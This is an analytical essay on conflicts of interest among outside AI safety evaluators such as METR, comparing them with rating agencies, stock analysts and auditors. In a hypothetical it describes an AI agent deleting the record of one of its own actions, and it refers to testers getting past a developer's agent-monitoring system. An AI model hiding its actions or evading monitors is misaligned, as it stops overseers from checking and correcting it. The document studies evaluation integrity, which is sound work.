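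The threat of losing business seems to have changed the ratings themselves, as well as which ratings the banks chose to buy. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one. If shopping alone explained the bad ratings, the tranches that only one agency was willing to rate AAA should have done worse. The paper also found that agencies raised their grades above their own models' results when a competitor was using more lenient assumptions.

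Self-review could remain a problem even if the government paid all rating agencies and assigned them to deals by lottery. No bank could then reward or replace an agency, but an analyst who had suggested a change to a pool of mortgages might still have to judge, a year later, whether the change had worked. Having another agency judge it would solve this, although the other two problems would return if the bank paid and picked that agency.

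Self-review should also lead to different mistakes than the wish to keep a client does. An assessor that wants to keep a client has reason to go easy on anything the client cares about, while one that wants to defend its own advice has reason to go easy only on the parts it influenced. It could be unfairly harsh elsewhere, for instance where the company rejected its advice, because a bad result there would prove the assessor right.

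### Safety frameworks that evaluators helped to write

METR helped prototype safety frameworks and still advises developers on them, but it also judges work done under them. Between September and November 2025, it helped companies develop their frameworks, reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and assessed the risks of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release. For 2026, it planned more advice on frameworks and regular risk assessments of whole companies.

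A safety framework can fail because the company doesn't follow it or because it requires too little. Suppose a framework, at an evaluator's suggestion, requires stronger safeguards once a model can do a month of AI research without help. If the company ignores that rule, the evaluator can say so without embarrassment. But if models turn out to be dangerous when they can do only a week of research, the company may have followed the framework, and the evaluator would have to say that the threshold it suggested was too high.

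METR has shown that it will criticise a company it works with. For example, it found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support a claim of very low risk. But this case is a weak test of self-review, because METR was judging Anthropic's argument and could reach that verdict without finding fault with its own ideas about what a framework should contain.

Outsiders can't tell when METR is judging its own advice unless they know what it advised. When METR told the US government about this work in 2025, it did not name the companies or the changes it had suggested. It has published its general template, so anyone can look for faults in it. Its private comments on a company's draft aren't open to the same scrutiny, and a reader of a later assessment can't tell which parts of the framework those comments shaped.

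### When general advice becomes self-review

Almost any expert who has published on AI safety has given developers some advice, so disqualifying everyone whose ideas a company has used would make little sense. General advice becomes self-review when an unfavourable answer would require the evaluator to criticise its own recommendation. Whether this happens depends as much on the question the evaluator is asked as on the advice it gave.

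| What the evaluator did earlier | What it can judge fairly easily | Where it would be judging itself |
|---|---|---|
| Published a test method that any company may use | Did the company use the method correctly? | Is the method good enough? |
| Suggested the level of ability at which stronger safeguards begin | Has the model reached that level? | Is the level low enough? |
| Reported a weakness and left the repair to the company | Does the repair stop new attacks? | Did the evaluator's first test miss something worse? |
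| Designed the repair | Did the company install it as designed? | Was it the right repair? |

Specific advice is riskier than general advice because the evaluator has fewer excuses if it fails. An evaluator can fairly blame a company for applying a published method badly, but has nobody else to blame if the company does exactly what the evaluator recommended for that company's systems. But an organisation that invented a widely used method may have more of its reputation at stake than one that suggested a single change to one company. METR's work on frameworks includes both general and specific advice.

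One way to reduce the problem is for someone else to set the criteria. METR has asked the US government to have its standards institute, NIST, lead the writing of formal standards for how and when developers should measure dangerous capabilities. An evaluator could then judge a company against a public standard rather than against its own earlier advice. But few people know enough to write such standards, and many of them work for evaluators. METR's staff, for example, contributed to AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard on the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations, and others may use that standard to judge METR.

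### Checking whether a company followed the advice

Following up on a recommendation is a normal part of an assessor's work. The assessor knows exactly what it asked for, and a company that expects a second visit has more reason to act. After its review of the gpt-oss tests, METR published its own count of the recommendations that OpenAI had adopted. The count showed readers how far OpenAI had responded, but not whether METR had recommended the right things.

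Evaluators go wrong when they assume a company is safe because it followed their recommendations. This is an easy mistake, because a completed list of recommendations looks like progress and the evaluators already believe in the items on it. A reviewer who had not written the list would be more likely to ask what it left out.

Testing a repaired system is a better check than confirming that the company followed a list of recommendations. METR has a preliminary agreement with OpenAI to retest the company's system for monitoring its AI agents, after an exercise whose results METR published in October 2026. If METR's testers get past the repaired system with a new attack, the repair has failed, whoever suggested it. A failed attack would be harder to interpret if METR had helped design the repair, because its testers might miss the same weaknesses that the designers did. A good result would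 be more convincing if the testers had no part in the repair.

Much of the advice in a safety framework can't be tested this way. Within about a year of the agencies introducing stricter models, borrowers were defaulting in record numbers and the old ratings were plainly wrong. But a framework meant to prevent a rare catastrophe might be inadequate for years before any event showed it, and until then the main check on the evaluator's advice would be other people's judgement.

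## How the wish to keep access can soften findings

An evaluator that refuses a developer's money still depends on that developer for access. If the developer decides after each assessment whether to offer another, the evaluator has an incentive to soften its findings so that it is invited back, much as it might if the developer paid it.

An evaluator that wants to keep its access may soften its findings even without a threat from the developer. Suppose it finds that the developer's monitoring software misses one attack in three. It could defend calling the software "inadequate" or writing that the software "leaves room for improvement". If it hopes to be invited back, it has a reason to choose the second phrase, which it knows the developer would prefer.

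### A model of the temptation

A small model, offered only as an illustration and using invented numbers, shows what the choice depends on. An evaluator with an unwelcome finding gains by softening it when

*cV* > *qR* + *m*

- *c* is the added chance of losing access if the evaluator is candid
- *V* is the value of future access to the evaluator
- *q* is the chance that somebody exposes the softening
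- *R* is what exposure would cost the evaluator, mainly in reputation
- *m* is the weight it places on honesty for its own sake.

Suppose future access is worth 100 to an evaluator, and candour adds a 20 per cent chance of losing it. The expected loss from candour is then 20. If softening the findings carries a 5 per cent chance of exposure, and exposure would mean a loss of 200, the expected loss from softening is 10. The evaluator therefore does better by softening unless it values honesty at 10 or more.

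Now suppose a contract or law guarantees access, and *c* falls to 0.02. It doesn't reach zero, because an annoyed company can still answer questions slowly. The evaluator's loss from candour is now only 2, so even one that cares nothing for honesty would report the finding plainly.

| Situation | Expected cost of candour | Expected cost of softening | Weight on honesty needed for candour |
|---|---|---|---|
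| Starting case | 0.2 × 100 = 20 | 0.05 × 200 = 10 | 10 |
| Guaranteed access | 0.02 × 100 = 2 | 0.05 × 200 = 10 | None |
| Access worth twice as much | 0.2 × 200 = 40 | 0.05 × 200 = 10 | 30 |
| Access worth half as much | 0.2 × 50 = 10 | 0.05 × 200 = 10 | None |
| Exposure twice as likely | 0.2 × 100 = 20 | 0.1 × 200 = 20 | None |

Employee-like access in an embedded assessment helps an evaluator find problems, but it also gives the evaluator more to lose. Apollo Research argues that some of the most severe risks may arise while a developer is using a model internally, often long before release. An evaluator that believes this will value access highly, because it can't do its most important work from outside.

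Softened findings are also less likely to be exposed when a report relies on confidential material, because few outsiders can compare it with the evidence. Employees can, but they may not be free to speak.

In the model, softening is a deliberate choice, although an evaluator might drift into it without noticing. The motive can also be less selfish than the model implies. A nonprofit may want access because it hopes to prevent a disaster. A commenter on Buck Shlegeris's post about outside assessment compared the evaluator to someone whose sibling confides everything in them. The sibling would stop confiding if that person told their parents about something serious, but a person who kept quiet would be partly responsible.

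An evaluator that wants to keep its access could tell itself that a mild report this year will let it catch something worse next year. It might be right once, but it could make the same argument every year, and a sincere concern for safety would make the argument more persuasive.

### What the developer weighs

The developer takes part when the evaluator's advice and the credibility of an outside assessment outweigh the effort and the expected harm from disclosure. That harm depends partly on what the terms allow the evaluator to publish.

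Suppose a developer values the credibility it gains from an assessment at 30 and the staff time it gives up at 20. It will accept an expected harm of up to 10 from the report. If it expects a candid report to do 25 in harm, it will decline the assessment or look for a more lenient evaluator. If the same evaluator also gives advice worth 20, the developer will accept up to 30 in harm, which is enough for it to tolerate the candid report.

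Useful advice gives a company a reason to invite an evaluator back after a critical report, which can make it safer for the evaluator to be candid. This is the best argument that trading advice for access could protect an evaluator's judgement.

But an evaluator that helps to shape a company's safeguards may also enjoy that influence, which it would lose along with its access. Suppose giving advice halves the chance that candour ends the evaluator's access, from 0.2 to 0.1, while the added influence raises the value of keeping access from 100 to 250. The expected loss from candour rises from 20 to 25, so the evaluator is under slightly more pressure to soften its findings than before.

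The effect of advice depends on which side needs the other more. An evaluator with a rare skill has some bargaining power over a developer with a problem its own staff can't solve. An evaluator has much less if several other groups could give similar advice, or if the developer could hire the person who gives it.

Developers also have a reason to tolerate criticism, because they benefit from the evaluator's credibility. Readers learn little from an evaluator that has never publicly criticized anyone, so a company that wants a convincing endorsement needs an evaluator that could have refused to give one. This incentive exists only if readers pay attention to an evaluator's record. A company that just wants to announce that outsiders have tested its model may be content with a soft report.

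Evaluators could also penalize developers that don't provide enough access. Shlegeris considers giving them low scores, so that a company with something to hide gains less by hiding it. But such a score no longer represents the evaluator's best guess, and the company can tell people that the evaluator doesn't know what is going on. AI Lab Watch, a project that rated AI companies' safety practices, initially gave Google a poor security score because the company had disclosed little. Some people at Google DeepMind found the ratings less credible as a result.

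### Stock analysts and private information

Researchers have looked for this kind of pressure among stock analysts, who forecast companies' profits and recommend whether to buy or sell their shares. Analysts usually work for brokerage firms, and the companies they write about don't pay for the research. But the companies' managers know more than outsiders about how the quarter is going, and before October 2000 they often shared this information privately with analysts they liked.

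Chen and Matsumoto (2006), in *Favorable versus Unfavorable Recommendations*, couldn't observe these conversations, so they looked for signs of them in the forecasts. An analyst who gets private information should predict profits better than rivals do. They compared analysts' relative accuracy before and after each recommendation, and found that it improved more when the recommendation was favourable.

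The University of Washington's *stock analysts likely punished for unfavorable recommendations* (2006) describes data covering roughly 20,000 recommendations from September 1993 to June 2002. Matsumoto said companies can shut an analyst out by not returning calls, canceling meetings, or refusing to answer the analyst's questions on conference calls.

The researchers found no significant difference in forecast accuracy after October 2000, when a new rule restricted private disclosures. This timing suggests that analysts who turned against a company had made worse forecasts because they lost access, rather than because they paid it less attention. The rule gave them no obvious reason to start paying more attention to companies they disliked. The later period lasted only about 20 months, though, so the researchers could have missed a small effect.

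Ke and Yu (2006) studied a more elaborate favour in *The Effect of Issuing Biased Earnings Forecasts on Analysts’ Access to Management*. Executives can usually sell their own shares only after the company announces its profits, so they want the share price to be high then. The price rises if profits beat the last forecast and if analysts are optimistic about the following year straight after the announcement. A helpful analyst might predict a profit of $2.20 a share early in the year and cut this to $1.98 just before the company reports $2.00.

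The last forecast in this example is biased but very accurate, and a hint from management would make it easier to produce. Ke and Yu examined forecasts by 7,871 analysts from 1983 to mid-2000. Analysts whose forecasts started too high and ended slightly low or exactly right were more accurate than others covering the same companies. Analysts whose forecasts went from too low to too high did not have the same advantage, so simply revising a forecast past the true figure can't explain the advantage.

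A one-standard-deviation increase in the favoured pattern went with a modest gain in relative accuracy of 2.86 points on a scale from 0 to 100. A similar increase in experience with the company went with a gain of only 0.41 points. Analysts who followed the pattern more often were also about one percentage point less likely to lose their jobs in the following year, against an average risk of 15 per cent. Both effects were larger among analysts who covered companies with heavy share sales by insiders and profits that were hard to predict.

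Many brokerage firms also earned fees by helping companies sell shares, which gave their analysts another reason to be kind. Ke and Yu found the same pattern at firms without this business. This is the study's most relevant result for AI evaluators that take no fees, because it suggests that access can matter even when the employer has no investment banking income to protect.

The evidence is still indirect. Ke and Yu never saw a manager give anyone a hint. They also counted as fired any analyst who moved from a large brokerage to a small one or disappeared from the database, and some of these analysts may have left for better jobs.

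The favoured analysts were more experienced, worked for larger firms and more often appeared in an annual ranking of star analysts. Ke and Yu think managers prefer to cooperate with analysts whom investors listen to. If developers think the same way, they have more reason to try to influence a well-known evaluator than an obscure one, because the well-known one has more to offer them.

Attentive readers may weaken the pressure to soften findings. Wang found in *Why Do Analysts Issue L T Earnings Growth Forecasts* that analysts were less likely to issue long-term forecasts to please managers when institutions such as pension funds owned more of the company. Institutions often employ their own experts, who can probably recognise a flattering forecast.

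### The rule against selective disclosure

Regulation Fair Disclosure, or Regulation FD, took effect on 23 October 2000. If a US public company deliberately gives important unpublished information to market professionals, or to shareholders who are likely to trade on it, the company must publish the same information at the same time. If the company discloses the information by accident, it generally has 24 hours to publish it after a senior official realises.

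Fairness to ordinary investors was one reason for the SEC's rule against selective disclosure. *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* (2000) also warned that managers could treat information as "a commodity to be used to gain or maintain favor". The SEC feared that analysts would slant their work to keep receiving information, and it cited reports that companies had excluded critical analysts from calls and meetings.

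The rule took away much of what managers could trade with analysts, but it did not cut analysts off completely. A company could still tell an analyst minor details in private, even if the analyst could combine them with other facts to reach an important conclusion. Managers also kept control over who spoke on public conference calls.

Mayew studied transcripts of these calls in *Evidence of management discrimination among analysts during earnings conference calls* (2008). Everyone can hear the answers, but an analyst who chooses the question may get information missing from their own private analysis. Analysts with more favourable recommendations were more likely to ask a question, and those who had downgraded a company tended to lose access. But a transcript doesn't show who was waiting to speak, so some critics may have chosen not to ask.

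*Casting Conference Calls* found that firms that gave a disproportionate number of questions to optimistic analysts later had more disappointing profits and corrected their accounts more often. An earlier version of the paper, *Playing Favorites*, uses Sealed Air, the maker of Bubble Wrap, as an example. Eleven analysts covered the company, but it let only a select few take part in its April 2007 call. Investors could have learned something from which analysts the company let in, and the same may be true of which evaluators an AI developer stops inviting.

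Brokerage firms host conferences where companies meet investors. *Access to Management and the Informativeness of Analyst Research* (2012) found that analysts at the host firms made more accurate and timely profit forecasts, and that share prices moved more when they changed their recommendations. This resembles trading advice for access, since the brokerage does the company a service and its analysts get access to management. Investors apparently got better information as a result. But accurate forecasts don't prove that the analysts were equally frank about everything else.

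Regulation FD works because a company can publish its profit guidance to everyone. A developer can't publish its unreleased model or instructions for defeating its safeguards, so evaluators will need some private access even under very strict disclosure rules.

### The exemption for rating agencies

The SEC faced a similar problem with credit rating agencies, which use confidential information in their ratings. It exempted them from Regulation FD if they used the information only to develop ratings and made those ratings public. The SEC knew of no cases of selective disclosure involving the agencies, and it reasoned that they existed to publish their conclusions.

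Jorion, Liu and Shi (2005), in *Informational effects of regulation FD*, found that stock prices responded much more to rating upgrades and downgrades after the regulation took effect. Stock analysts had lost private information that rating agencies still received, so investors probably learned more from a new rating than before.

This supports the idea behind embedded assessment, that someone can study confidential evidence and give the public a useful conclusion. It doesn't show that the agencies' judgements became more candid. Prices might have responded more strongly just because investors had fewer other sources. The same industry gave its highest grades to mortgage investments that later failed, so access to private information did not make all its ratings reliable.

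The Dodd-Frank Act, Congress's response to the financial crisis, removed the exemption in 2010. The rating agencies argued that little would change, because the rule's list of people companies couldn't tell had never included them, and companies could still share private information with anyone who agreed to keep it confidential. Ali, Li and Kyung tested this claim in *How Dodd-Frank’s Revision to Reg FD Affects the Timing of Credit Rating* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017).

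A study of ratings from 2006 to 2014 found that, after the change, agencies were more likely to downgrade a company in the five days following its profit announcement. The study infers that managers had begun to hold back bad news, so agencies learned it later, along with everyone else. Agencies that depended on these companies for fees may also have been reluctant to press them.

Another possible explanation is that the same law made agencies more liable for inaccurate ratings, which could have encouraged them to wait for public confirmation. If the researchers are right, though, a company can soften an assessment without influencing the assessor's judgement, because managers who are free to decide what to share can share the good news first. An AI evaluator who receives information this way could write an honest report that is still too positive.

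### The dispute over future access in AI

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, covers current ties such as owning shares in a developer or working there. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that it can't address the use of future access to influence an evaluation. He gives the invented example of Andy, an evaluator who fears the company will never invite him back unless his report is glowing, and says no specific question on the AEF-1 checklist would catch Andy's conflicts.

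Andy also has a lucrative job offer from the company, and his sister owns shares in it, so the example doesn't isolate the effect of access. But the objection is sound. An evaluator can sell its shares before an assessment begins, but it can only give up its hope of returning by promising never to come back and discarding what it has learned about the company.

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter rules out money or any "other reward" that depends on the findings. Another assessment could count as a reward, so an explicit promise of more access for a more favorable report would clearly break this condition. An unspoken expectation is harder to forbid, because neither side has agreed to anything.

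Disclosure would help somewhat. The test in METR's conflict-of-interest policy, which Bak-Coleman (2026) quotes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, is whether a reasonable outsider would trust an assessment materially less if METR published its staff's conflicts in full. METR could apply the same test to its own plans, and tell readers whether it was discussing further access with the developer while it wrote the report.

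Future access matters more to some evaluators than to others. When the commenter on Shlegeris's post compared evaluators with Arthur Andersen, Shlegeris agreed that the tension was "pretty concerning" but said Redwood was mostly not in that position, since exclusion wouldn't threaten its survival. He was answering the commenter, but his reply also bears on Bak-Coleman's objection.

In the model, however, the evaluator is tempted to soften its findings when access is worth 100, even if losing it would not close the organisation. A researcher who has spent a year preparing an experiment on an unreleased AI model would still hate to lose the chance to run it. Redwood's staff have joined METR in two projects at OpenAI, so Redwood has at least something to gain from good relations with the company.

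METR's experience suggests that candid assessors don't always lose access. Anthropic gave METR much deeper access in October 2026 even though METR had criticised the February risk report, and OpenAI invited METR back twice after it complained about gaps in the Hugging Face evidence.

These cases don't show what would happen after a report that threatened a major release. Mowshowitz points out that nobody was forcing OpenAI to sign its November agreements. If a developer quietly stopped inviting an evaluator, outsiders might never hear about it.

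Ke and Yu encountered a similar problem with stock analysts. Analysts who didn't produce the favoured forecasts were more likely to lose their jobs, so a study of those who remained could be misleading. Even if no AI evaluator changes its findings to please a developer, developers could end up working mainly with evaluators that were lenient to begin with.

### Several developers and other work

An evaluator that works with several developers loses less if one of them excludes it. Suppose its future access is worth 100 in total and four companies each provide a quarter. A candid report about one of them then puts only 25 at risk. With a 20 per cent chance of exclusion, the expected loss from candour is 5, compared with 20 if a single company provided all the access. That is less than the loss from softening in the example.

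That calculation assumes the other three companies don't react. They might see a harsh report as proof that the evaluator is fair, or as a warning about what it could write about them. If all four would withdraw together, working with four offers no more protection than working with one.

METR's Frontier Risk Report shows another way to spread the risk. According to Shlegeris, METR withheld some information about which company did what and deliberately made the companies very hard to compare. When readers can't tell which developer a finding is about, that developer has less to fear from it and less reason to punish the evaluator. But this also makes it harder for customers and governments to hold a particular company to account.

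The open letter asks developers to admit several evaluators and let them explain where they disagree. An evaluator that softens a finding then runs a greater risk of another reporting it plainly. But each evaluator also becomes easier to replace, particularly if they all do similar work. The arrangement is therefore most useful when evaluators study some of the same evidence and can publish separately.

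An evaluator excluded by a company can still do work that needs no developer's permission, such as testing public models, studying models with downloadable weights, or taking government contracts. This protects individual researchers only if they would be willing to do that work. Someone who joined an evaluator to study the newest unreleased models may not be satisfied with a grant to test last year's public ones.

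Apollo sells a monitoring tool, Watcher. Revenue from ordinary businesses would make Apollo less dependent on any frontier developer, but if the developers became large customers, Apollo would have sales as well as access to lose.

Evaluators with plenty of other work are in the best position to report bad news, but developers decide which evaluators get access. A developer worried about what an evaluator might find has good reason to choose one that badly wants to be given access again.

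## How close working relationships shift judgement

An evaluator can adopt a developer's point of view without wanting anything from the company. Suppose an evaluator finds that an AI agent deleted the record of one of its own actions, and an engineer says the agent was freeing up disk space. An evaluator who has worked beside the engineer for two months, and found them careful and honest, may accept the explanation without asking for the proof a stranger might want.

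That trust may be well founded. But an honest engineer can still be mistaken, and it is the evaluator's job to check.

### Bias that people don't notice

In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) call the gradual version of this process "moral seduction". They argue that most professionals never decide to slant a conclusion, but small pressures accumulate and each judgement seems justified at the time. An auditor might accept one doubtful estimate because the client's explanation is plausible, then accept the next because it resembles the first. Professionals who don't notice the pressure tend to think that outsiders exaggerate it.

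If this is right, readers can learn very little from an evaluator's sincere assurance that it is unbiased. Penalties for dishonesty won't help much either. They can deter an evaluator from knowingly softening a finding to keep its access, but one that has been morally seduced may never realize it is biased.

This theory is hard to test on real audits because nobody knows what the same auditor would have concluded while working for someone else. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) avoided this problem by assigning people to sides.

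### Auditors judging the same accounts for different clients

The first experiment involved 139 auditors from one of the four largest US accounting firms, with an average of five years' experience. Each read five short cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. In one, a chain of sports shops had sold lifetime memberships and counted all the money as income for that year. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them as its auditor, and the other half that they were working for an outside investor. All of them said whether they would accept the company's figures. (Nine later withdrew their answers.)

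Auditors working for the company accepted its accounting 29 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for those working for the investor. A gap this large would be fairly unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.037). The company's auditors also valued the disputed items slightly more favourably, but that difference was not statistically significant.

The effect is small, but the auditors had unusual reasons to be strict. They had all recently moved from Arthur Andersen after its conviction, and the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias". The client was hypothetical, so none of them had to face a disappointed manager.

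### Whether paying for accuracy removes the bias

The second experiment used 112 members of the public in groups of four. Two played the buyer and seller of a company called E-Settle, and the other two advised them. Everyone read the same information. Each adviser gave a public opinion on the price, then a private estimate that only the researchers would see.

The researchers asked advisers to make their private estimates as impartial as possible. They paid an extra $3 to advisers who came within $3 million of the $14 million valuation by a panel of eight professors. Favouring the client at this stage could not help the client and could cost the adviser the bonus.

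| Average private estimate of E-Settle's value | Buyers' advisers | Sellers' advisers | Expert panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second experiment | $9.8 million | $17.6 million | $14 million |
| Third experiment | $11.3 million | $16.5 million | $14 million |

The reward for accuracy did not remove the bias. The advisers knew their role had influenced them, but they badly underestimated how much. Buyers' advisers thought it had lowered their estimates by about $130,000 on average, but those estimates were $4.2 million below the panel's figure.

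Moore and colleagues also varied how the advisers earned their main pay. Some received a fixed fee, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some hoped the client would reward them with future business. These differences had no significant effect on the private estimates. An evaluator that refuses a developer's money could therefore still be biased in this way.

The hope of future business changed the advice. Only 17 per cent of advisers with that hope endorsed their client's valuation as it stood, compared with about half of the others. The other 83 per cent suggested changes, two-thirds of which moved the price further in the client's favour. The groups were small, but this suggests that people who want more work may try to be useful rather than just agreeable.

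The third experiment, with another 112 people, tested whether a closer relationship made the bias worse. Some advisers never met their clients, some sat beside them and exchanged paperwork, and some first spent a few minutes chatting about their home towns and hobbies. The bias appeared again, but closeness made no significant difference. Advisers who never met their clients were somewhat less biased than the rest, though this could have been chance.

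These results suggest that taking someone's side is enough to bias a person, even without friendship. They provide little evidence about long friendships, because a few minutes of conversation is very different from months in a shared office.

An evaluator that helps a developer strengthen a safety argument is doing something like the job of the advisers in the experiments, who were practising advocacy. If it later has to judge the argument, it may remember the company's reasons more easily than the objections. The comparison is weaker when the evaluator advises the company to look harder for danger, as METR did in some of its advice on the gpt-oss tests, because an evaluator that spends its time telling a company what it has missed is practising criticism.

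The rewards were also tiny compared with the value of an evaluator's reputation, and nobody faced punishment for a biased answer. Moore and colleagues acknowledge the lack of punishment as a serious limitation. They also accept that participants may have wanted their private answers to match their earlier public ones, but they expect working professionals to feel this pressure more strongly.

### Rating analysts who joined companies they had rated

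Credit analysts often leave rating agencies for companies they have rated. A generous rating just before such a move might be a favour to the future employer, or the company might have become safer.

*Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) separated these explanations by using other agencies' ratings as a benchmark. Suppose two agencies give a company an A rating in January. By December, the agency whose analyst is about to join the company has raised its rating to A+, while the other has left its at A. If the company's finances had improved, the second agency should have noticed too. The researchers call the method "difference-in-differences" because it measures how the gap between the two agencies' ratings changes.

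"Revolving Doors on Wall Street" found that credit analysts inflated their ratings of future employers before moving to them. It found no evidence that they inflated the ratings of other companies, so general leniency is not a good explanation. Market measures of the hiring companies' credit quality also indicated that the inflated ratings had become less informative.

The study doesn't show what the analysts were thinking. Some may have traded a good rating for a job. Others may have come to admire a company, which would make them rate it generously and want to work there. Investors would have received a misleading rating either way.

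The prospect of a job can also encourage good work. *The Job Rating Game* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019) explains that, in theory, analysts' moves from rating agencies to investment banks could make ratings better or worse. If banks hire analysts for their skill, ambitious analysts have a reason to be accurate.

Elisabeth Kempf's study of analysts at Moody's supports part of this argument. According to ProMarket, analysts who later changed jobs were on average no worse at rating their future employers' securities, but they became worse at rating them during their last year at Moody's. This makes the months before a move more worrying than a general hope of working in the industry one day.

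### Inspectors who work inside banks and nuclear plants

GovAI cites nuclear power, banking, and food and drug manufacturing as industries where assessors already work on site. Rules in some of these industries limit how close an assessor can become to one company. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long capped a resident inspector's time at a single plant, traditionally at seven years. US law also generally bars a senior bank examiner from joining a bank they oversaw until a year after leaving the regulator.

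The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also imposes rotation on auditors, requiring the partner who leads an audit to hand over after five years. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues considered this change more cosmetic than real, because the accounting firm can stay. A new partner may see the accounts afresh, but has the same employer and the same incentive to keep the client.

These rules show that lawmakers and regulators take familiarity seriously, but they don't show that rotation keeps it from affecting judgement. The limits are also too long to have affected any AI assessment so far, since the fixed visits have lasted from a few days to a few months. Rotation may help with friendship and habit, but it won't stop a newcomer from adopting the company's point of view, because the advisers in the experiments became biased within a single session.

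Frequent rotation would also be hard for a small evaluator. According to Gyges, METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees. If it replaced all six people at Anthropic every year and never sent anyone back, it would run out of staff in less than six years, even if every employee took a turn. Each new team would have to learn Anthropic's systems from the beginning. Replacing one or two people at a time would preserve more of that knowledge, but the newcomers would learn the company's habits from the colleagues who stayed.

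Gyges also contrasts METR's staff with bank supervisors, who work for the government and can get people into serious legal trouble. In Gyges's view, METR's staff would mostly be spending time with their own friends or their managers' friends. An inspector who befriends a plant's engineers still represents a public authority, and everyone in the building knows it, whereas METR's team has to maintain professional distance without legal powers.

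### Shared offices, friends and funders

In a statement that Gyges quotes, METR acknowledged that some of its staff had "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some AI developers' employees. METR's staff could therefore know people at a company before they started to assess it.

Gyges argues that METR would probably fail the standards for accountants, who would generally have a conflict if they had dated or lived with the people they audited. The personal history of an audit firm's managers would matter too, because managers control the auditors' careers. Readers can't tell from METR's general statement whether any such relationship affected a particular assessment, so the statement is a reason to ask questions rather than proof that METR's staff broke a rule.

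Gyges also traces METR's origins to an organisation funded by what is now Coefficient Giving, a philanthropy whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges writes that METR seems to have mostly cut its tie to Coefficient, but its recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected Coefficient's money to reach METR, but admits to having no proof.

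Bak-Coleman finds the same names at several evaluators. For example, Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was a founding adviser to Transluce. Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, another organisation in this field, advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and later directed an AI programme at the philanthropic organisation Longview. Many of these groups grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible and has long funded work on AI risk. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to the movement.

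These shared beliefs could make an evaluator stricter or more lenient. Someone who took up this work because they feared that AI could cause a catastrophe may be especially strict about that danger. They might also give too much credit to a developer whose staff seem to share the fear, or pay too little attention to harms their circle rarely discusses.

Giving several evaluators access would help with these blind spots only if the evaluators differ. Four evaluators whose staff share friends, funders and training might all overlook the same thing. An outsider who sees four reports that agree could easily be more reassured than the evidence justifies.

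### Job talks during an assessment

Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team examined internal data and staff surveys and interviewed about 15 employees. One of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. Bak-Coleman reports that METR disclosed this when it published the results in November. METR also answered "No" to AEF-1's question about whether any evaluator was working for the developer at the same time.

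The answer "No" was accurate, because someone discussing a job does not yet have it. But the Cornaggia study and Kempf's findings both suggest that an assessor's judgement of a future employer is least reliable just before the move. A reader who saw only the "No" would have missed the more important fact that the assessor was discussing a job.

The evidence also left plenty of room for judgement. METR writes in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. Its main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Lorica, different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Honest people could choose methods that give different figures within that range.

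None of this shows that the job talks changed the result. It is also unclear which result Anthropic would have preferred. A high estimate might impress investors, and Bak-Coleman says the assessment was carried out before the company sold its shares to the public. But a high estimate might also lead to demands for stronger safeguards, because rapid acceleration is a safety concern.

METR published at least one partly unwelcome conclusion from the same project. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models in use in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. This is some evidence that the team could still disagree with the company, although it can't show that every close judgement was unbiased.

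The disclosure lets readers ask when the talks began, which parts of the analysis the evaluator worked on and whether a colleague checked that work. Without those answers, readers can only be a little more cautious about the whole assessment, which is unfair to the rest of the team if the evaluator had a minor role.

### Former employees know where to look

Few people have the skills to assess frontier models, and many of them have worked for a developer or might want to. Excluding them all would leave evaluators with staff who were more detached but easier to mislead. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge more generally that the people with the strongest interests in a subject are often those who know most about it.

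Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and contributed to the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. Luke Hewitt advised OpenAI on the risk of AI persuading people, and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated OpenAI's GPT-4o. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 doesn't cover recent work like this, whereas the scientific journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

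Former employees could improve an assessment because they may know which internal records exist, which teams disagree and which official explanations are incomplete. But they may also have friends at the company, hold its shares or have helped build the system under review. Some leave with a grudge, which could make them unfairly harsh.

Expertise is a much weaker reason to accept a conflict of interest from job talks than one from past employment. An evaluator that refuses to hire former employees loses their knowledge of the company, but talking to a company about a future job teaches an assessor little that helps with the assessment. An evaluator could let an assessor who is in job talks explain technical details to colleagues while another person makes the close judgements. On a small team this may delay the report, particularly if the person in talks is the only one who understands part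 of the evidence.

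## What evaluators may publish and how candid they have been

An evaluator can reach an unbiased conclusion and still have no right to publish it, because evaluators get access by signing agreements that give the developer some control over what they tell the public. When Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture in September 2026, it acknowledged that no standards yet existed for how embedded evaluators should report their findings. Each evaluator therefore has to negotiate its own terms.

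### How developers control what reaches the public

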